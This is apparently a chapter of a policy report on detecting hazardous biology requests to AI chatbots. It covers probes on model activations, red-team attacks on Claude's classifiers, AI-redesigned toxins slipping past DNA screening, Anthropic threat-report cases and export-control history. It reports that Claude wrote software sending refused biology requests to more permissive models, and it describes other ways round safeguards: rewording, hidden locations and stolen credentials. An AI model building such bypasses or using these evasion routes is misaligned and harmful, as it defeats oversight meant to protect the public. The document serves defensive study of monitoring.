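A keyword search for the names on a control list can miss a listed agent if the request doesn't name it. The pharmacy student could ask how "the active ingredient in wrinkle injections" became a medicine, and a search for "botulinum toxin" would find nothing. The model would still have to work out which substance the student meant before it could answer, so its activations should contain that information. This is the main reason to hope that a detector on activations would handle rewording better than a keyword list. But activations also contain traces of the wording, so this depends on the detector responding to the meaning instead.

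### Meaning is available, but a probe may not use it

Wang and colleagues, whose simple probes failed on unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, also asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful. The models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts and almost all the harmless ones. The probes had caught at most 43% of harmful prompts from the same collections. These collections were public, so the models may have seen similar prompts in training. Even so, the gap suggests that the models could have supplied much better information than the probes extracted.

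The probes had reacted largely to the form of a request, but Wang and colleagues tested this by rewording only harmless prompts. A probe that depends on form would presumably miss some harmful requests in an unfamiliar form, though they did not measure this.

There is some evidence that individual features can follow meaning. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected features that separated texts expressing a personality trait from texts that did not. A language model then paraphrased all 500 pairs of texts for each trait, and the same features still passed the selection test. The extraversion feature was active on 446 of the paraphrased texts that expressed the trait and 148 of those that did not. The openness feature passed too, although it was active on only 208 of the texts that expressed openness. A personality trait also affects the tone of a whole text, whereas a reference to a listed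 toxin may take up two words.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives a reason to worry about obscure list entries. It compares stable features, which reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, with unstable features, which do not. The unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and the stable ones to phrases or to concepts with many possible wordings. The unstable features were also rarer, active on about 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. A rarely active feature may therefore be more likely to depend on spelling, and most listed agents seldom appear in ordinary text.

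### Does a feature respond to similar text?

Researchers label a feature from passages on which it is active, so those passages can't show where it should have been active but was not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test for these gaps in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 short passages on which the feature was active, and the model wrote ten new passages with the same property. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it is active. If a feature for watermelons is active on seven of ten new passages about watermelons, its sensitivity is 0.7.

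The team deliberately gave the language model no label for the feature. A wrong label would have produced the wrong kind of passage, making the feature seem unreliable when only the label was wrong.

Most features did well. The team examined 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, taken from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Someone who checked one of those 23 in the usual way would have seen a clear concept but no sign that the feature missed at least four-fifths of similar passages.

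The new passages could have been bad imitations, so human judges compared a sample of them with the originals without knowing which were which. The judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from that feature's known examples. They gave genuine examples the same rating 83% of the time, so poor imitation explains few of the failures.

One known cause is absorption, in which training can leave a general feature inactive wherever a more specific one is active. For example, a feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra. Similarly, a monitor that relied on a general feature for toxins could miss botulinum toxin if the model's SAE had a separate feature for it.

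Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. A developer may need a large SAE to get a feature for a rarely mentioned agent, but that feature may respond less dependably. The figures also probably overstate sensitivity for the features that matter for control lists, because Tian and colleagues left out any feature for which they could not find 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that was often inactive on a shortened version of its own examples. These two rules excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.

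### Tests with true paraphrases

A new passage about watermelons can differ in meaning from the old one. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead used true paraphrases and measured how often a feature active on the original text stayed active on the paraphrase. It studied TopK SAEs, a common design that keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each input and sets the rest to zero.

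This cutoff makes some features fragile. Suppose k is 3 and the student's question gives scores of 6 for medicine, 5 for history, 2.1 for toxins and 2.0 for muscles. The toxin feature is active, but if a paraphrase swaps the last two scores, it becomes inactive even though its score has hardly changed. In the study, where k was 128, one feature ranked 128th on the original sentence and 155th on the paraphrase. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time.

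In the team's largest GPT-2 SAE, common features stayed active on 95.6% of paraphrases and rare features on 58.5%. On a separate, larger set of texts, rare features stayed active on 46.7%. At that rate, a monitor that relied on one rare feature would miss more than half of reworded requests.

"Rare" features here are those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. The researchers excluded rarer features from these averages because they had too few cases. A feature for a single listed toxin would almost certainly be active on less than 0.5% of inputs, so neither sensitivity study measures the features that a list-based monitor would need most.

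The results also depend on the model. Rare features stayed active on 93% to 99% of paraphrases in a small Qwen model but on only 65% to 67% in Gemma 2 9B. The studies disagree on the cause. Huang and colleagues found that allowing more active features made rare ones less dependable, while the size of the SAE made little difference. Tian and colleagues found that size mattered and that allowing more active features helped. They used different models, SAE designs and tests, so it is hard to tell which finding would apply to a current chatbot.

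Training can partly correct this problem. Huang and colleagues added a penalty that applies when a feature active on the original text falls below competing features on the paraphrase. The penalty raised the figure for rare features in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5% on the separate texts, with almost no loss in reconstruction. It helped slightly in the Qwen model and not at all in Gemma.

A monitor could use several features. If three features each had a 60% chance of staying active and failed independently, at least one would stay active 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the time. They would probably not fail independently, because an unusual phrasing that affects one feature is likely to affect related ones. A monitor could also check every token, whereas Huang and colleagues averaged the activations across each short text before testing it. For both reasons, a monitor built from several features would probably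 do better than 46.7%, though nobody has measured by how much for hazardous biology.

### Attempts to get past Claude's safeguards

Paraphrase tests measure how ordinary variation in wording affects detection. An attacker can watch which requests fail and adjust the next one, so a detector that works on ordinary paraphrases may still fail against someone trying to defeat it.

Cunningham and colleagues tested both situations. On recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information, their best probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful answers. The people behind those attempts were not adapting to this probe, so the figure does not show how well it would work against someone who did. To test attackers who could adapt, the team paid outsiders to attack complete systems.

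The participants looked for a single approach that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A system failed seriously if one approach worked on more than five of the eight. By the team's usual standard, an approach worked on a question if the answer had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The table gives the results for the team's four systems.

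| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Approaches that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The failure rate fell by about half once a classifier judged each answer together with its question, which fits the idea that a system is harder to defeat when it reads more of the meaning. The final system, which included the probe, had the lowest failure rate. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and the one serious failure took 30 hours to find.

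The counts are too small to support fine distinctions. If the final system had been no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious failures on average. The chance of seeing one or none would then have been

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

A result this good would therefore happen by luck about one time in eight. The same calculation for the single exchange classifier gives about one in five. Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that judging whole exchanges helps. How much the probe itself adds is much less certain. It always worked alongside a text classifier, and the team also changed the questions, the payments and the protected model between some of the tests.

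### What a determined expert could do

A participant may send thousands of messages while improving one idea, so attempts are not independent, and the final rate does not mean that an expert has one chance in 198,000 of succeeding. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, and can then reuse the approach until the company notices and corrects it.

Hours of work are a more useful measure than the number of attempts. The 1,736 hours are roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. That is a serious obstacle for someone acting alone on impulse, but a well-funded group could afford several employees. The tests cannot show what testers would find with ten years of work.

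Cunningham and colleagues report that no participant in the paid programme found an approach that worked on all eight questions against the cascade of two text classifiers. Experts outside the programme did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in that row of the table therefore depended on who took part in the test as well as on the system. The paper reports no similar success against the final system with the probe, but the earlier result is a good reason not to treat that system's zero as a guarantee.

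The rates also combine every kind of attack, so they do not show how much rewording achieves by itself. Very long prompts are a separate problem. A rate per attempt is also of little use for assessing work that someone spreads across several sessions or models.

### Redesigned proteins

DNA manufacturers have met the same problem with genetic sequences. Their screening software mostly compares orders with known sequences of concern. A protein-design model can change many of a protein's amino acids in ways meant to preserve its shape and active parts. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

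In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a group led by Microsoft researchers tested whether screening software would recognise harmful proteins redesigned with AI. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, they generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum neurotoxin. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

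A Microsoft researcher recalled that the early designs, variants of ricin, "sailed right through" the screening software. The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) states more cautiously that not all the tools could detect the designs reliably. After the developers patched their tools, the tools detected an average of 97% of the designs that were more likely to keep working, according to computer predictions.

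All of this was done on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would have been dangerous. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues studied the question in the laboratory, using harmless proteins in place of toxins, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. Their results suggest that the design tools they tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and differs enough from the original to escape the patched software. That is reassuring about current tools, though harmless proteins may not behave exactly like toxins.

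An order may also contain only part of a gene, which gives the software less to compare. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched tools on fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA). A 2024 American framework calls for screening sequences of 200 nucleotides or more, and recommends that tools handle sequences as short as 50 by October 2026. The researchers cut up the genes for 5,505 proteins of concern, nearly all redesigned, and for 1,036 harmless ones. They counted a protein as flagged if the software flagged any of its fragments.

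They scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of hazardous and harmless proteins that the tool classifies correctly. FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. For example, a tool that flags 90 of 100 hazardous proteins and 10 of 100 harmless ones scores 0.8, and one that flags 75 of the hazardous proteins and 25 of the harmless ones scores 0.5.

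Two of the four tools did about as well on fragments as on whole genes, down to about 50 nucleotides. The third missed more hazardous proteins as the fragments got shorter, and the fourth raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better, but at 50 nucleotides the scores still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. The test was also easier because the researchers included only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had recognised at full length.

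Among single fragments, detection fell as similarity to the natural sequence decreased. The patches therefore let the software detect sequences that differ more from the natural one, but it still detects resemblance rather than function. Wittmann and colleagues expect it to become less effective as design tools improve. At present, those tools seem largely unable to produce working proteins different enough to make the software useless.

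*Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues for screening by what a sequence does, since comparison with known sequences can rule out only known threats and their close variants. Such comparison can also flag harmless sequences because they come from a regulated organism. Screening by function is the biological equivalent of reading meaning. Wittmann and colleagues say that no system that predicts function is ready for use on real orders.

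### Why a fixed list does not protect by itself

Ricin was on the control lists before these tests, and its entry already covered recognisable redesigns. The software still missed many redesigned proteins, and caught most of them only after its developers had seen examples and updated it. Even for the first version, DNA companies had to compile the sequences themselves because, as Microsoft points out, government databases are not organised by sequence.

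A chatbot developer would be in a similar position. A control-list entry for botulinum toxin doesn't include the various ways people might refer to it, so the developer has to supply varied examples, pay people to attack the detector and retrain it when they succeed. The results on Claude suggest that this work, combined with a detector that checks questions and answers together, makes evasion considerably harder, but not that it makes evasion impossible. A detector that nobody updates will probably get easier to defeat as attackers learn and their tools improve.

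Better analysis of the text or sequence may eventually stop helping. A 50-nucleotide fragment can be too short to be unique to a dangerous protein. Wittmann and colleagues think a reliable decision would then probably require other evidence, such as information about the customer and their other orders.

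## Can a detector see who is asking, and why?

Export licensing officials consider the recipient, the destination and the end use (what the recipient will do with an item) as well as the item itself. Under catch-all rules, a suspected weapons end use can bring even an unlisted item under control. A detector on a model's activations has only the text that the model is processing as evidence, which is usually the current conversation, any files the user has uploaded and any instructions the developer has added.

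### What one exchange can contain

A developer could probably train a probe to recognise statements like "I'm studying for a pharmacy exam", but it would only detect a claim, which a poisoner could make too. Other facts about the pharmacy student aren't in the text, such as where the request came from, who pays for the account and whether the company has banned the same person before. A developer could insert some of these facts into the prompt, but a company that already has them in a database doesn't need a probe to recover them.

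Evidence about end use can be spread over several conversations, as in a case from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for German-made magnetic sensors through a distributor in China, and claimed that the Russian customer wanted them for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic found that the requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed mundane. But the same person also had Claude write briefings for a director that explicitly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A detector that scored each exchange separately might have flagged the briefings, but probably not the emails to suppliers.

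### Five cases from biology

The report also describes five cases of biological research that worried Anthropic. In all five, people used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service and hid their location. Anthropic calls its detector a "biological safety classifier" and doesn't say whether it reads text or activations. This makes little difference to whether it can detect who is asking and why, because both kinds of detector depend on the same words.

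In May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

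Both of those clues were in the application, so a detector could in principle have picked them up. The investigation also found much that the application didn't contain. It linked the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers got some of their own access to Claude through resellers, and they built a system that sent requests to another company's model when Claude would refuse them.

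Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the software that diverted biology requests to more permissive models, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals. A biology detector would probably have classified these conversations as ordinary programming. Claude also helped edit later documents from the chikungunya project, which suggests the research continued after the classifier blocked the application.

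The second case, also from May, concerned how avian influenza adapts to mammals. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all of it took place on two of the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judges that they gave limited, mostly clerical help. The institutional setting seemed credible, but the plan as a whole worried Anthropic, as did labels in the data suggesting that the research group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the account.

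The classifier did not block a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour for a state-associated laboratory. The application described work on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The account was connected to a network that Anthropic had already banned, and it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Developers can sometimes find a pattern by combining the scores of all the exchanges on one account, but here that would have mixed the laboratory's research with other customers' work.

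The other two cases involved toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. In one, a researcher compiled an atlas of venom toxins and built software to optimise them, with the stated goal of developing painkillers and other medicines. The atlas could also have been a starting point for harmful compounds related to toxins on the Australia Group's list. Anthropic learned from the conversations that the work belonged to a state-supported programme. Other grounds for concern came from outside the conversations. International compliance assessments had raised questions about research on this class of toxins in the same location.

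In the last case, a researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national programme and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude. The researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. A detector that looked for names would have found little in the finished reports. The instruction to be vague was itself in the text, but a scientist might give it for an innocent reason, such as protecting unpublished results.

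The classifier let most of the work on toxins proceed, as Anthropic intended. The company built it to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were studying new compounds. A detector based on a control list might have flagged more of the venom research because it was connected to listed toxins. A reviewer would then have found a stated medical purpose, which may have been genuine.

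### What the cases show about intent

Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and says it does "not assert that they intended harm". It withholds the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could endanger them.

Intent may be missing from a conversation even when the user is honest. The report gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of its scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If such a scientist used a chatbot today, neither a detector nor a face-to-face interview would reveal the programme's purpose, because the scientist would not know it.

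Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* begins with scientists who were using the models "to create potential biological weapons", a stronger claim about intent than Anthropic made. The same article quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* repeats Anthropic's caution about intent. Neither article quotes an outside biologist or arms control specialist on the five cases, and outsiders can check little because the names are withheld. Anthropic chose the examples itself and also runs the kind of programme it recommends as a remedy.

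Knowing a user's institution isn't enough to establish why they are asking, either. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Flagging users by institution therefore produces its own false positives, but an institutional tie can still be useful alongside a detector.

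In the invented case where 18 of 5,000 flagged exchanges were harmful, precision was 0.36%. Suppose half of the harmful exchanges, and 2% of the harmless ones, came from accounts that hid their location. If reviewers examined only those accounts, they would find 9 harmful exchanges among about 109. Precision would rise more than twentyfold, to 8%, but reviewers would miss the other 9 harmful exchanges. The gain would also be smaller if more harmless users hid their location, as many people do for ordinary reasons. If 20% of the harmless exchanges came from such accounts, precision would be only 0.9%.

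### Verified access

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. These resemble export licensing in that the company checks applicants before granting access. It then relaxes some safeguards for them, so it no longer has to infer a user's purpose from each request.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. By September 2026, it had enrolled the first participants, who use the less restricted Claude Mythos. By November, any life scientist could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Neither announcement explains in detail how Anthropic decides who qualifies.

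OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out terms for organisations that want to use its main models for biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a separate model for life scientists. The OpenAI help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a more limited scheme for selected customers.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What is still restricted or monitored |
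|---|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted life scientists, at first only in US organisations | Claude Mythos, with safeguards suited to professional research | All other safeguards stay on, and Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations with a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits their mission | OpenAI's main models for approved biological work | The customer must monitor its users and report suspected misuse within 24 hours |
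| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Organisations doing beneficial research with good oversight and security | A specialised life sciences model | Only approved users in secure settings have access |
| Special Access Program (OpenAI) | Selected institutions that have service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation and monitors for abuse |

The terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research come closest to a licence application. An organisation must describe its intended use, and a false or outdated answer is a breach of contract. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work, genomics and supervised teaching. Applicants also answer questions about protections against misuse by their own staff, including confidential reporting channels, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person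 responsible for oversight.

Verification can greatly reduce false alarms. If 4,500 of the 4,982 false positives in the invented example came from scientists whom the company then verified, and their work no longer triggered the detector, 482 would remain and precision would rise from 0.36% to 3.6%. This assumes that none of the 18 harmful exchanges came from a verified scientist. If one did, the relaxed detector might miss it, and the company would rely on its original checks and any monitoring that continued.

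The researchers in Anthropic's five cases might have passed many of these checks. They were working scientists, and research on a virus fits the mission of a virology institute. The company would more likely have rejected them because of their country or their institution's military ties. So verification, like a probe, doesn't reveal a person's intent, but it does give the company someone to hold responsible and evidence from outside the conversation.

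The five cases are good evidence that a classifier alone cannot separate beneficial from harmful research. None of them involved a verified user, so they don't show how well user verification would separate the two.

### Who gets left out, and who gets in

One objection to these programmes is that private companies decide which scientists can use the best tools. OpenAI can suspend an organisation's access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund, and the terms mention no appeal. The plan by Bloomfield and colleagues for restricted biological data does include a right of appeal. The US government's part in Anthropic's programme adds some public oversight, but it may also make access depend on American foreign policy.

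The conditions favour large organisations. A drug company probably already has compliance staff and a procedure for background checks, while a small laboratory may have neither. The pharmacy student could not apply to OpenAI's programme alone but might be covered if the university joined, since supervised teaching is an approved use. Joining would take a lot of administrative work, even though textbooks already answer the student's question.

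Scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve have no such option, however harmless their work. Most of the 35 or so research efforts the company found were ordinary civilian science, and researchers in places where chikungunya circulates have an obvious reason to study it. Programmes can become less restrictive. GPT-Rosalind was available only in the United States in April 2026, but OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but a subscription does not by itself give verified access to Mythos.

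Anthropic can point to the avian influenza case as evidence that its restrictions work, since the researcher had to use weaker models. The chikungunya case suggests a limit, because the platform could send requests that Claude refused to a competitor's model. One company's restriction achieves less if another company offers a similar model with fewer safeguards. Excluded scientists may also turn to resellers, which makes it harder for Anthropic to tell who is using its models.

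Impersonation is a problem for any system that relies on identity. After the first bans, the chikungunya platform's operator continued with consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also describes services that use credentials stolen from legitimate companies, in the part of its report on competitors who copy its models. A verified laboratory's credentials would be especially valuable to steal because they would come with weaker safeguards.

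Requiring identity documents can make false accounts harder to open. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* describes a revised privacy policy that would allow such checks on consumers. Those who refuse might face anything from extra filters to a complete block. The policy doesn't apply to business customers, although some users in the biology cases reached Claude through business services. A document check also can't show who types the questions once the account is open. OpenAI's terms require customers to review who has access and report any unauthorised use.

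### Is scoring activations more private than reading conversations?

Identity checks and investigations require a company to collect more information about its users. One argument for detectors on activations is that they can avoid some of this collection. A probe scores a conversation without anyone reading it, and the company can discard the activations immediately. For the great majority of users, whose scores never trigger an alarm, this is less intrusive than having an employee read what they wrote.

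The privacy advantage comes from automation rather than from activations, since a classifier that reads text also produces a score without a human reader. Activations aren't anonymous, because the model computes them from the user's words. A company could train a probe to look for signs of illness or political opinions as well as for toxins. Privacy depends more on what the company looks for, how long it keeps conversations and who can read them after an alarm than on whether it monitors text or activations.

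In most serious cases, somebody has to read the flagged conversations. A high score doesn't show what the user asked, and most flags are false alarms, so banning an account on the score alone would mostly punish innocent people. In the biology cases, Anthropic relied on details in the text, such as the military institute in the grant application and the request to keep the toxins vague. It shared findings from the chikungunya investigation with government authorities and other AI companies, so a mistaken suspicion could harm a scientist more than an interrupted answer would.

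Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires keeping some data. Under zero data retention, a company doesn't store its customers' conversations. A detector could still stop an answer while the model was writing it, but reviewers would have nothing to read afterwards and could not connect requests made over several weeks. The chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of its users' conversations.

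Anthropic has proposed a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Conversations stay on cloud systems that the customer controls. Anthropic's automated monitoring runs there, and the customer's own staff review the flags by default, so conversations can be scored without the AI company reading them. This would suit a drug company that wants to keep its molecules secret but worries about a rogue employee. It would work less well when the institution itself is the concern, as with the military institute in the chikungunya case, because the reviewer would work for the organisation under suspicion.

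The system was not yet available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. In the meantime, eligible cybersecurity customers that already had zero data retention could keep it. Anthropic announced no such exception for life scientists, so by default a laboratory that uses Mythos has to let the company store its conversations for 30 days.

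## What has running control lists taught?

Life scientists need permission to get certain kinds of information from Claude Mythos. In 2012, the Dutch government required a virologist to get permission before publishing such information, and the resulting dispute lasted until 2015.

### A licence to publish

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists use ferrets as stand-ins for people, so the result suggested H5N1 might be able to cause a human pandemic. Fouchier submitted the work to the journal *Science*. A US biosecurity advisory board first recommended leaving out details of the method, then voted 12 to 6 in March 2012 to support publishing a clarified version.

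The following month, the Dutch government treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export, because highly pathogenic H5 viruses were on the EU's list of dual-use items and the same regulation covered technology for producing a listed item. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) reports that no European government had done this before. The maximum penalty for publishing without a licence was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later.

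Dutch officials turned to export law partly because they had few other options. Van der Bruggen (2015), a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, says in the slides *Gain-of-Function Debate* that they saw a licence as "the only instrument available". The cabinet told parliament in a letter that it had no policy for dual-use research at the application, research or publication stage (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). American officials handled the same manuscript, and a similar one by an American and Japanese team, through the advisory board without using export law.

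Fouchier's hospital challenged the licence requirement in court. Charatsis describes the arguments over the exemptions for basic research and for information in the public domain in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. Fouchier argued that his work was basic research because he wanted to understand how flu viruses become transmissible, and that other scientists had already published his methods. The ministry replied that the project's overall aim might be basic research, but the individual experiments had practical aims.

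In September 2013, a district court sided with the ministry. It held that making the virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal and that known methods had produced new results. The judges read both exemptions narrowly because they thought the regulation was mainly meant to prevent the spread of weapons. They also said that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research.

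An appeal court annulled that judgment in mid-2015 without deciding whether the work counted as basic research. Fouchier already had his licence, so the judges thought he had nothing to gain from a ruling. The government then told parliament that the export control system remained intact and that researchers still had to check whether they needed a licence before publishing, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid* (2015). Van der Bruggen thought the legal basis was still unclear.

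This makes it difficult to train a detector on legal categories. A probe learns from labelled examples, and a scientist, a ministry and two courts failed to produce a settled label for one manuscript. A label from one country also may not apply in another. American export rules count applied research as "fundamental" if scientists would ordinarily publish the results, whereas the EU definition excludes work directed mainly towards a practical aim. Charatsis quotes a participant in an earlier study who asked, "how do you know whether they are doing basic or applied research?" A detector could recognise that a manuscript was about H5N1, which nobody disputed, but it could not resolve the question on which the licence depended.

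The law also relied on borders that matter little for information. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), van der Bruggen told an interviewer that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though readers abroad could read it within minutes. Charatsis adds that a journal's editor and reviewers may each be in a different country, so it is unclear who exports what to whom.

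The government was also limited to two choices. It could refuse the licence, which would have been censorship, or allow publication in full. Enemark proposes a third, a permit to send the complete findings to a list of named scientists who need them. The government would also give the findings to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention, so that other states would not suspect a secret weapons programme. This would probably help the careers of the scientists who did the research less than ordinary publication would.

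A chatbot developer is better placed to use this third option because each answer goes to one user, whereas a journal article goes to everyone. Verified access works much like Enemark's permit. The Dutch case therefore gives some support for combining detectors with verified access, so that the developer can respond to a flag by checking the user instead of refusing to answer.

### Classifying a sequence and predicting what it does

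American officials had meanwhile considered replacing their list of select agents. In 2006, the advisory board that later reviewed Fouchier's work suggested defining dangerous organisms by the properties their genes encode instead of by name. A laboratory can alter an organism until it is unclear whether the listed name still applies, and DNA companies were making it easier to build an organism from its sequence. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) examined the idea.

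The committee distinguished classification from prediction. Classification means deciding whether a new sequence belongs to a known group, which existing software could do. Prediction means working out from a sequence alone what an organism would do, which the committee considered infeasible for the foreseeable future. Predicting what a single protein does is easiest. It is harder for groups of proteins that act together, and hardest for whole organisms. Whether a microbe causes disease also depends on its host and surroundings, so predicting it would require understanding all three together. The committee thought this might take decades, or even more than a century.

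Besides an agent's biology, officials consider public perception, economic impact, intelligence reports and the availability of treatments when they decide whether to list it. The National Research Council calls the designation a matter of policy, so nobody could derive it from a genome, however much biology advanced. A genome model's activations might therefore contain information about a virus's biology, but they could not show whether officials had listed it. The list may be in a chatbot's training data, but then a probe would be detecting a memorized fact, which a developer could look up more reliably.

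The committee recommended keeping the list and defining the boundary around each name more clearly. It described measuring how many of an agent's parts a sequence contains and how similar each part is to the original. The boundary should include plausible modifications but exclude known organisms that are not select agents. To draw it, scientists would need a database of sequences from each listed agent and its closest unlisted relatives.

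This advice also applies well to detectors. A probe for a listed agent needs near misses too, like the legitimate questions that He and colleagues paired with forbidden ones. The checklists that Cunningham and colleagues used to grade answers are a counterpart to the first measure. But there is no way to measure the distance between two conversations as exactly as comparing two DNA sequences letter by letter.

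The committee also described a "yellow flag" system for sequences that might be dangerous but did not belong to a select agent. Scientists would collect these sequences in a central database, add evidence about what each one does, and review whether it deserved a flag. The flag would have no legal force, so scientists could update the system faster than officials could amend a regulation. The committee offered the system for consideration but did not recommend adopting it, because it had not examined the costs.

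Some of the committee's technical claims are now out of date. In 2010, it wrote that efforts to design new proteins had had a few modest successes, but programs such as RFdiffusion3 now produce them routinely. Its view of whole pathogens has held up better. The signals that Wei and colleagues found in Evo 2 were too weak for reliable prediction, and Wittmann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no system for predicting function was ready to screen real DNA orders.

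The committee opposed a dedicated effort to predict the properties of select agents, because the ability to predict which sequences are dangerous also makes it easier to design them. A very accurate hazard detector for a protein model could create the same problem. Yu and Olson tried and failed to steer a design model with a "hazard" direction, which suggests that the problem is not yet acute. The risk would still be a reason to limit who can use such a detector, and those limits would make outside checks harder to arrange.

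### Amending the schedules after Salisbury

The nerve agent used in Salisbury in March 2018 was not listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The treaty's broad definition of chemical weapons already made the attack illegal, but the agent was not covered by the system of declarations and inspections.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed an amendment on 16 October 2018, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia objected at first but relented after making its own proposal, TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds novichok to banned list* reported. Member states adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), an observer's account, describes a difficult year that ended in a few seconds, with one fall of the gavel for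 both decisions.

The amendment then took effect fairly quickly. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains that changes to the schedules bind every member 180 days after formal notification, without needing ratification. The UK government's *94nd session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* gives 7 June 2020 as the date the new controls began. That was 27 months after the attack, and reaching agreement had taken more than a year of that time.

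A company can change a detector, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier, much faster than 193 states can agree to amend a control list. If a new nerve agent became known, a developer could add examples to its detector long before diplomats had agreed on an entry. Developers would lose this advantage if they waited for the official list.

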